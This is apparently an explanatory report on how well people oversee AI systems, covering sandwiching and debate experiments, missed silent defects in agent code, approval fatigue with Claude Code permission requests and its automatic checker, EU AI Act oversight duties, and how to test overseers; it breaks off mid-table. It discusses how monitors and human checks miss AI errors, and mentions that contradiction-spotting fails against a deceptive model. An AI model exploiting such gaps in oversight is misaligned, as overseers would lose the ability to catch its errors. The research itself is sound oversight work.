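A radiologist who doubts a flag from an AI tool can look at the marked region and decide whether the flag is right. It is much harder to judge a long legal argument, a large program or the work of an AI agent, a system that plans the steps towards a goal and carries them out with other software. The overseer may lack the knowledge to recognise a mistake, the time to look for one, or a usable record of what the system did.

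Even a complete record of an AI system's work can be of little use. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes five cooperating agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to produce two city names. Anyone could check those names faster with a map and a list of presidents than by reading the messages, but there is no such shortcut for most long pieces of work.

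### Sandwiching

Research on "scalable oversight" looks for ways people could supervise systems that know more than they do. To test a method, researchers need judges who can't tell right answers from wrong ones unaided, and someone else who can. The "sandwiching" design, which Cotra proposed in 2021, uses an AI model that knows more than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model with some form of help. The experts take no part until the end, when they supply the true answers. Researchers judge the help by how close the non-experts come to what experts would have achieved.

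*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which people's only help was conversation with the model itself. On questions testing factual knowledge and reading comprehension, people who talked with the model did better than the model alone or people working without it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-examined these conversations in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on the factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who ended up with a wrong one had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Questioning the model at length therefore doesn't seem to have produced the good results. People may instead have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to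 the rest.

The pattern does not prove this, because harder questions probably lead to longer conversations, and the pattern did not appear for reading comprehension. But such a policy could beat both the person and the model without anyone spotting a flaw in the model's reasoning. It would also stop working once the model had all of the person's knowledge.

### Two experiments on simple forms of help

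Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects most participants knew little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. For each one, they guessed, questioned GPT-3.5 (an early language model) for as long as they liked, and answered again. When the researchers asked it directly, the model correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the people also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation.

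People's accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answers. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the overall benefit from the arguments was not statistically significant.

Signal detection helps explain the shortfall. People rejected the model's wrong answer in 72 of 192 cases, a hit rate of 38%. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of its correct answers, their false-alarm rate. Together, these rates give a d′ of about 0.6. Correct answers were three times as common as wrong ones, so people could beat the model only if their hit rate was more than three times their false-alarm rate, but it was only about twice that rate.

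In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. These 40 cases show real oversight, but Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that made consistent errors or was good at deceiving people.

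People who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong. This is the study's most promising result, though the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

The second experiment gave people better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

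The freelancers who received suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. A separate group of ten people who searched the web without any AI also scored 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers. Neither GPT-4's answers nor its suggestions seem to have added much to what people could find on their own.

People were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Each correct detail that people confirmed may have increased their trust in a wrong conclusion, much as correct explanations misled people in the medical-imaging study.

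Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. In the first wave, people with suggestions did slightly but significantly worse than people without them, perhaps because the suggestions divided their attention. The gap disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer and let people search for longer, but that wave was smaller.

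The study tested two simple kinds of help, using two-answer questions and models from 2023, so it doesn't show that non-experts can't be helped. It does set a standard for other methods, which should help people do better than they would by simply accepting what the AI tells them.

### Debate

In a debate, two copies of an AI system argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. Two recent studies compared debate with a single AI adviser who argued for one answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known developments in science and technology, with 507 human judges across five experiments.

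| Study | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, debate improved people's judgement and a single adviser did not. These results are more encouraging than those of Recchia and colleagues' confirmation-bias study, but the baseline was also easier to beat. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, someone who always agreed with the adviser would have scored 50%, because the researchers told it to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Always agreeing with the AI in Recchia and colleagues' experiments would have scored 75%.

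The final accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The judges started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Five commercial language models, all weaker than the one that debated, chose the right statement in 85% to 93% of cases without any debate. A person who could trust one of these models would be right much more often by asking it than by judging a debate. But debate is meant for situations in which nobody knows whether the AI can be trusted, and a modest gain may still be valuable in those situations.

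The researchers got the best result by grouping judges who had each read the debate and combining their answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident ones. When groups discussed the debate instead, the discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

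Votes help most when people make different mistakes, and shared AI advice could lead them to make the same ones. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper based on the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to establish anything, but if the critique had been wrong, a vote among its readers would have been unlikely to correct the error.

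*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AAAI conference in which participants rated AI reviews above human ones on several points, including technical accuracy, in a survey with 5,834 responses. These ratings are opinions, and the people who gave them may not have checked everything. Among the 45 scientists who judged AI reviews for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), one thought a criticism of some code seemed correct but had not read all the code. Others verified criticisms with another AI tool.

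### Programs that pass their checks

An overseer can run a program as well as read it, which ought to make errors easier to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six small tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it had a "silent" defect that the checks did not detect. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions.

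People readily noticed the visible failures but resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Many had apparently treated the passed checks as proof that it did.

Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants' experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the share they resolved, so an organisation's most frequent users of agents may not be the best at overseeing them.

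People spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also said they checked more thoroughly when they succeeded, but their confidence was about the same either way. Asking overseers how thoroughly they checked may therefore be more informative than asking how sure they are. However, the thoroughness ratings only reflected changes in one person's behaviour from task to task, and could not be used to tell which of two people was more thorough.

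The catch rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. In between, people saw how their first solutions had turned out. Practice could also explain the rise, but the result fits the older finding that feedback helps people stay attentive.

### Approving an agent's actions

Some agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many requests.

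The approval rate alone can't establish this, because most requests are harmless. A comparison within the same product gives better evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may find it easier to judge whether a plan is what they want than whether a line of code is safe.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

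The company was promoting auto mode and did not report how often the testers or the checker blocked harmless commands. The testers were also working in a test environment where they had little to lose. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), each participant handles 18 actions, 11 that the task requires and 7 that go too far. This design could supply the missing measure because researchers can calculate a false-alarm rate as well as a hit rate.

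Even so, Anthropic's figures cast doubt on the usual idea that a person will catch what other safeguards miss. The checker let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused only six of them. If the testers had reviewed everything the checker allowed, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### How scientists oversee agents

A dangerous command is visible on the screen, but some errors show only in how an agent reached its result. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks. They describe three ways of overseeing an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering it before it starts.

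In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used one fly's data for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the error only when they audited the agent's steps. This case illustrates the broader argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

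Live monitoring adds time pressure to the same problem. In a task about walking, the laboratory's lead researcher looked at a graph of the left and right front legs rather than trying to follow everything. The legs should move in alternation, so if they didn't, something had already gone wrong. But this check would miss some errors. One programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame, and the graph would still look plausible.

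Steering means setting limits and giving instructions in advance. The scientists disagreed about how much to tell the agent. If they gave it few instructions, it had to choose more of the method itself and could choose badly. Giving it many meant that the scientists did much of the thinking, and the agent's supervisor worried that they might "smuggle a solution" into the task. Detailed instructions also require someone who can foresee what might go wrong.

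This is fieldwork, so it shows how errors escape notice but not how often. In each case, the scientists relied more on their knowledge of biology and their own methods than on knowledge of how language models work. An agent's account of its own reasoning, like other explanations a language model writes, is a poor substitute for the scientists' knowledge.

Better displays may not be enough for people to judge AI work accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked a standard record of an agent's steps missed small but important errors. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

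### When the answer key is wrong

All of these experiments need someone who knows the right answers, which is becoming harder to arrange. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions from specialists in each area. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. The researchers had first marked several of its answers wrong, but the specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers turned out to be right. Two other problems left a convention unspecified, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

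Other tests have this problem too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics tests and found broken evaluations.

A test of overseers can go wrong in the same way. Suppose it contains 100 AI outputs and the answer key counts 20 of them as wrong, but five of those are really correct. An overseer who judges every output correctly will reject only 15 of the 20 and get a hit rate of 75%. An overseer who shares the experts' mistakes will get 100%, so the test would rank the worse overseer higher.

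Planted errors solve part of the problem, because the tester knows that the altered outputs are wrong. But the unaltered outputs may contain errors too. If four out of 80 unaltered outputs do, a perfect overseer will reject those four and appear to have a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Testers can ask experts to recheck each case where an overseer disagrees with the answer key, much as the physicists did with Astra's answers. This will miss mistakes that the overseer and the key share, so the experts should also recheck some of the cases where the two agree. A more serious problem is that sandwiching depends on experts who know more than the model, and such experts may soon not exist for some kinds of calculation.

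### Checking the evidence instead of the work

An overseer who can't check work may still be able to check evidence about it. The strongest evidence is a formal proof, in which a computer verifies every step. Chandra and colleagues mention that AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI released that solution with a formal proof. An overseer can know that the conclusion of such a proof holds without following it line by line.

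The overseer still has to understand what the computer has verified. The formal statement must match the original question, and the proof must not depend on extra assumptions. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but it won't reveal a requirement that the specification leaves out. Some of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study broke requirements that were easy to overlook. If a specification had omitted those requirements, the defective code could still have had a valid proof.

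Tests are weaker evidence because they cover only some of the situations a program will run in. To rely on a test, an overseer needs to know which errors it would detect. The test in the fruit-fly task compared only the final number with the expected one. Checking the average for each fly would have exposed the shortcut, but only someone who understood why biologists calculate those averages would have thought to do so.

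Who writes the tests also matters. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that AI-written tests can look adequate but are worse than human-written ones at finding real faults. If the same model writes both the program and its tests, the same mistake may end up in both.

Routine approval of commands is probably the easiest duty to hand over to an automatic checker, because people do it so badly. Someone then has to decide whether the checker is good enough, which is system approval. They would need to know its hit rate and false-alarm rate on the kinds of command their own organisation runs. After improvements, Anthropic's checker missed 7% of artificial attacks in tests, but the company warns that this is not its miss rate in ordinary use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

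Other duties are harder to hand over, such as deciding what a program should do, whether a method is acceptable in a given field, and whether anyone wants the agent to take a particular action. A hospital pharmacist who can't write code might notice that the specification for a dosing program doesn't mention kidney disease, while a programmer who read every line might miss it.

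## What proof of competence do the EU AI Act and its guidance ask for?

The EU AI Act requires competent people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but it sets no test or pass mark for their competence. It splits responsibility for oversight between a system's provider and its deployer. For the head-scan tool, these are the company that sells it and the hospital that uses it.

Under Article 14, the company, as provider, must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively, and must deliver it in a way that enables overseers to understand, override and stop it. The company can build measures for this into the tool or identify measures for the hospital to carry out. Under Article 26, the hospital, as deployer, must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

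| Provision | Who must comply | Duty | Record of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Provider | Make a system that people can oversee effectively | Technical documentation |
| Article 14(5) | Provider and deployer of remote biometric identification | Ensure that two people confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Log of who checked the match |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Assign people with competence, training and authority | None on competence |
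| Article 27 | Some deployers | Assess effects on fundamental rights before first use | Description of the oversight measures |
| Article 4 | All providers and deployers | Support the AI literacy of staff | None specified |

The provider faces the clearest demand for proof. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, still requires the technical documentation to "demonstrate" that the system meets the requirements, including Article 14. The provider of a radiology tool could describe its display and manual, or report an experiment measuring what share of the tool's errors radiologists caught. The Act does not specify which of these is enough.

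The hospital has more freedom, unless the provider's instructions limit it. If they listed a test with planted errors among the oversight measures, the hospital would have to run it, because Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the instructions. But a provider trying to sell its tool has little reason to require such a test.

### Does anyone have to understand the system?

Article 14 requires that overseers "are enabled" to understand the system. On a weak reading, the company could meet this requirement by giving radiologists a clear manual and a good display for the tool, whether or not anyone learns from them. A stronger reading also requires that typical radiologists who follow the manual can then recognise the tool's failures.

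The strong reading fits the article's purpose better, because the article requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively and that the oversight aim to prevent or minimise risks. If trained radiologists cannot recognise a tool's errors, the tool fails both requirements, however good its manual is. The experiments on apartment prices showed that extra information can even make people worse at catching errors. The weak reading does have some support in the text, since the duty concerns how the company provides the system and applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

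Even the strong reading concerns typical users. Article 26 covers whether a particular radiologist understands the tool, because it requires the hospital to appoint people who have the necessary competence. A hospital that appointed someone unable to recognise the tool's common errors would probably breach this duty, even if that person held a certificate. But the Act does not require the hospital to test the radiologist, so the hospital might never find out that the radiologist lacks this competence.

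Inspections might not reveal whether staff understand a system. The Omnibus allows officials of the Commission's AI Office, which supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models, to examine records and question staff on site, but staff could honestly say they understand the system and be wrong.

Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission notes in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

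### Two people for each biometric match

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a watchlist. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

A second person helps most if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each of them rejects 60% of wrong matches, like overseer A. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm 16% of wrong matches (0.4 × 0.4), and together they will catch the other 84%. If they always make the same mistakes, they will catch only 60%. Two faces that look very alike will probably fool both of them.

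*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the technology unit of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), distinguishes between two people who decide one after the other and two who decide without knowing each other's answer. The second arrangement keeps either person's judgement from influencing the other's. The Act's word "separately" suggests this arrangement but does not clearly require it.

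The system's log must identify the people who checked a match. An authority could use it to find out who confirmed a wrongful identification, but not whether they were good at comparing faces.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, so the safeguard may be missing where a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

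### Later dates and exceptions

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus did not change their wording but postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

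Some systems will be exempt from the rules for longer. If a company lawfully placed a model of its tool on the market before a cut-off date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For other systems, the length of the exemption depends on which updates count as significant. An update that looks minor to the company could change which scans the tool gets wrong, and therefore what the radiologist has to know.

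The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit the provider's duties, including those in Article 14, for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. This power does not extend to Article 26. A hospital might therefore have to appoint competent overseers for a medical tool even if the Commission had relaxed the provider's duty to make the tool easy to oversee.

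The Omnibus moves AI in machines out of most of the Act and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. The list of provisions to carry over includes Article 14 but not Article 26. A manufacturer could therefore have to build a robot that people can oversee, while the factory using it would have no duty under the AI Act to choose people able to oversee it.

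### A weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4 already applies, and it covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026 it has required them only to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

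Lawmakers said they made the change because a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small companies in particular. Critics could reply that an organisation can now meet the duty by offering a course from which nobody learns anything.

The change probably matters less for overseers than it seems. Article 26 still requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, and a general rule about literacy does not cancel a specific one about oversight. General AI literacy is also a poor substitute for the ability to catch errors, as the experiment with Estonian students suggested. A hospital would learn more about its radiologists' competence by testing them than by sending them on a literacy course.

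### Guidance and standards still to come

The Commission has to publish guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. The Omnibus added Article 26 to the provisions the guidelines must cover, so they should also explain what "necessary competence" means for a deployer. In May 2026 the Commission still described this guidance as future work.

Technical standards may matter even more, because the law presumes that a provider who follows a harmonised standard meets the corresponding requirement. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

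The writers of the oversight standard will in practice choose between the weak and strong readings of Article 14. Few companies will pay for an experiment if the standard accepts a manual and a list of display features. If it instead requires evidence from representative users, companies will have to find out whether people can catch a tool's errors before they sell it.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a non-binding consultation text, do not address proof of competence because they cover only whether a system counts as high-risk. Human involvement does affect that classification, however. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as a system that compares a person's finished decisions with their earlier ones, provided it is not meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.

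A company can therefore cite human review as a reason the oversight rules do not apply to its system. It makes this assessment itself and must document it before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation. But if the reviewers accept nearly everything the system suggests, the system has more influence than the company claimed. A company that relies on this exemption should have evidence of what its reviewers do.

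### What the data protection supervisor advises

The EDPS paper gives much more practical advice than the Act. It offers no legal interpretation and does not represent the EDPS's policy. It may still have some influence, since the EDPS will supervise EU institutions' AI systems under the Act.

The paper defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, so a signature alone would not qualify. It rejects a dozen common assumptions, including that explanations improve oversight and that people and machines work better together. The experiments with explanations and the averages across many studies broadly support its doubts about both.

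Other assumptions concern the workplace more than the overseer's skill. One is that overseers have real authority. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear rules for when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

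Another assumption is that overseers will try to prevent harm. Robodebt, an Australian system that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices when the two differed. Many employees processed the notices without proper review, because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

A test of individual skill would have missed the main problem in both countries. A Polish adviser could have had a high d′ in an exam and still changed nothing at work. Besides competence, Article 26 requires authority and support, which need separate evidence, such as records of what managers did when staff overrode the system.

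The EDPS paper also warns against relying on human oversight to make up for a defective system. An organisation that expects people to catch errors may put less effort into testing the system. The paper's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsuitable cancer treatments that many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge.

Its main practical recommendations are:

- **External audits.** Auditors should regularly examine how far overseers depend on the system, whether they see its output before or after forming their own view, how usable the display is, and whether the workplace encourages people to challenge it.
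- **Training with failures.** Overseers should see cases in which the system was wrong and learn how to respond to the most common ones.
- **Awareness checkpoints.** Short tasks during normal work, such as a question about a scenario or a simulated fault, should refresh overseers' attention and record how alert they are.

The audits would need better evidence than the paper's example, the rate at which Spanish police officers agree with VioGén. By the paper's own account, that rate may only reflect trust in the tool.

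Exposing trainees to failures could plausibly reduce automation bias, as it did in research on industrial process control that the paper cites. But seeing early errors did not help people in the experiment with greenhouse gas figures, so a trainer should probably point the errors out and explain them.

The checkpoints come closest to measuring performance, because the organisation knows the right answer to each one. Threat image projection, which inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images that security staff check, already works this way. The paper concludes there is an "urgent need" for standard ways to measure how well oversight performs.

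### Awareness of automation bias

The Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system (automation bias), and compliance with this requirement is especially hard to prove. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act relies too heavily on providers, because both the system's design and the setting in which people work can cause automation bias. A provider can add a warning to the screen, for example, but it does not decide how many scans a radiologist has to read in an hour.

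They also question whether the law should require awareness of automation bias at all, rather than regulate the risk of that bias directly. The evidence supports their doubt, since AI training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from ChatGPT's errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias. This would let the requirements change with the evidence, but it would also make them less predictable for companies. An auditor would still need to decide what to accept as proof of competence. The share of wrong outputs that overseers reject would be more informative than whether they know the term "automation bias".

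### Checklists or performance tests

Langer and colleagues describe two ways in which auditors could check compliance with Article 14, and there is a reasonable case for each.

Checklists fit the way auditors already work. An auditor can quickly confirm that a system has a stop button, that overseers have taken a course and that someone has told them about automation bias. Checklists also give small companies without a compliance department a clear target. Without a clear target, some may avoid useful systems because they cannot tell what the law requires. Others may defend almost any arrangement, since they can usually argue afterwards that it was the best possible.

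But it is hard to know when a checklist is complete, because it could cover the skills overseers need, how long they may work without a break and many other conditions.

In a performance test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while testers record whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. An organisation can also use these tests to compare two displays or two ways of arranging the work. The tests measure the ability the Act is supposed to secure, but they take effort, and a result from one hospital may not apply to another with different patients or staff. It often takes several studies to reach a reliable conclusion, for instance about which kind of explanation helps.

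Langer and colleagues suggest adding a performance test when the checklist does not give a clear enough result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. The physicians in Pakistan would have passed the checklist item on training, and nothing on the form would have given the auditor a reason to look further.

It would make more sense to test wherever errors could do serious harm, and again after any update that may have changed which mistakes the system makes. Article 14 partly supports this, because it requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider could also run one large experiment for all its customers. Each hospital would then only have to check whether its own staff performed about as well as the experiment's participants.

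### "Meaningful" involvement in data protection law

European data protection law has faced a similar problem for longer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation can avoid these restrictions by involving a person, so regulators and courts have had to decide when that involvement is real.

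The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), from the EU's data protection authorities, require human review to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 of the GDPR to Uber's deactivation of some drivers' accounts, because it found the human involvement little more than symbolic. The EU's Court of Justice held later that year, in the *SCHUFA* case, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

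The EDPS paper similarly advises organisations to treat a system as if it were making the decisions by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

This approach improves on a checklist because it looks at what people do with the output. But it mainly measures how much overseers influence decisions, and that influence can be harmful. A court looking for signs of independent judgement might well find them in the record of overseer B, whose overrides added errors. It might also doubt the independence of an excellent overseer who rarely disagreed with a very accurate system. The authorities' guidelines mention competence but, like the AI Act, do not explain how to measure it.

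### Evidence before use

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) proposes reversing the burden of proof. It reviews 41 policies and concludes that people are largely unable to perform the oversight such policies require. The policies can therefore do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use.

Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could adopt the system only after public review and approval. The EDPS paper cites Green when it recommends public evaluation and approval before use. It adds that authorities should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights instead of relying on people to correct them.

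The proposal addresses the main weakness of the AI Act, which is that an organisation can start using a system without knowing whether its overseers can catch errors. But delaying a system can also harm people if it would have improved decisions even with mediocre oversight. Evidence from a short trial might not predict how overseers perform after a year. Public approval also suits a government agency better than a private bank or clinic, though a regulator could require the evidence from a bank or clinic without a public vote.

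The closest thing in the Act to proof of competence is the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. Certain deployers of Annex III systems must complete it before first use, update it when relevant facts change and notify the national authority of the results. The duty applies from 2 December 2027. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

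The assessment must describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight, but it need not show that the oversight works, and the deployer does not need the authority's approval. The assessment is also not required for AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, such as the head-scan tool. Still, the Commission could use the template to ask whether the deployer has tested its overseers, and what share of wrong outputs and what share of correct outputs they rejected; deployers without these figures would have to leave the answer blank.

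## What test would show that an overseer can catch the failures they answer for?

A convincing test gives overseers a known mixture of wrong and correct outputs and records what they do with each. Airports, spacecraft engineers and medical schools have long run such tests, and a hospital could borrow from all three to test the overseers of its head-scan tool.

### Listing the failures

The hospital first has to decide which failures it expects the radiologist to catch. Gaube and colleagues use a similar tool as an example and name three risks: missed findings, delayed diagnosis and unnecessary treatment. Several kinds of failure could lead to these.

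| Failure | Source of examples | What the radiologist should do |
|---|---|---|
| The tool flags thickened membrane, calcium or a tumour as blood | Past false flags | Reject the flag |
| The tool leaves a bleed unflagged | Past misses, or detected bleeds with the flag removed | Report the bleed |
| The tool marks one bleed and overlooks another | Scans with two bleeds and one mark removed | Confirm one and add the other |
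| The tool analyses a blurred or incomplete scan | Damaged copies of good scans | Disregard the output and request a new scan |
| The tool never receives the scan | A simulated loss of connection | Notice this and read the scan unaided |

Listing the failures an overseer answers for may reveal some that nobody could catch. For example, if the screen looks the same when the tool finds nothing and when it never ran, no radiologist can catch the failure to run. The hospital should then change the display before it tests anyone.

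The test should score each type of failure separately. In the experiment with greenhouse gas figures, people caught most of the wrong digits but less than a third of the errors that they could spot only by knowing the reporting rules. A radiologist could likewise reject nearly every false flag and still overlook most of the bleeds that the tool misses.

### Finding and making examples

Real errors make the best test cases, but the most dangerous ones are scarce. In its evaluation, RAPID ICH raised 203 false alarms and missed only eight bleeds. A hospital would need several datasets of that size to get enough real misses for a test.

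The hospital can construct more misses by removing the flag from old scans in which the tool detected a confirmed bleed. This changes only the tool's output. However, the bleeds a tool detects are probably easier to see than the ones it misses, so a radiologist's score on these examples may be too high. The hospital can check by comparing scores on constructed misses with scores on the few real ones.

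Asking an AI that writes text to make mistakes on purpose may not work. When Peh and colleagues instructed a language model to state a falsehood about the test materials, it refused all five times, and sometimes its explanation revealed the planned error. They now use a program to insert errors into the model's replies, choosing kinds that studies have found to be common in machine-written summaries, such as omissions and unsupported additions.

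The test also needs to include correct outputs. When NASA tests people who look for cracks in spacecraft, it includes sound parts because an inspector who called everything cracked would find 100% of the cracks (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021, *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*). According to Prosser (2023), NASA's trials in the 1970s contained no flawless specimens, so nobody could estimate how often inspectors raised false alarms.

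Some of the correct outputs should be hard to accept. If every correct flag in the head-scan test marked a large, obvious bleed, a radiologist could pass by rejecting anything doubtful. The test should therefore include small bleeds that the tool found but most people would overlook.

### How many errors are enough?

Suppose a radiologist catches all ten planted errors in a test. Someone whose true hit rate was 74% would also manage this about 5% of the time, because 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence, a perfect score on ten errors therefore shows only that the hit rate is above about 74%. For a perfect score on n errors, the general formula is:

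lowest plausible hit rate = 0.05^(1/n)

Catching five out of five failures shows, with 95% confidence, that an overseer's hit rate is above 55%. Catching 29 out of 29 shows that it is above 90%, and 59 out of 59 shows that it is above 95%. NASA applies the same arithmetic to its inspectors, who must show with 95% confidence that they detect at least 90% of cracks of a given size. One of its approved methods requires at least 29 flawed specimens.

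Planting errors avoids two problems with testing an overseer on ordinary outputs. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, the overseer would have to check about 2,900 outputs to encounter 29 errors, which would take 145 hours at three minutes each. Somebody else would also have to establish the right answer in all 2,900 cases, because nobody knows in advance where the errors are.

But a perfect score is a harsh requirement. The table shows how often overseers with different true hit rates would pass four tests, each of which can show that an overseer's hit rate is above 90%.

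| Planted errors | Misses allowed | Pass rate if true hit rate is 90% | If it is 95% | If it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
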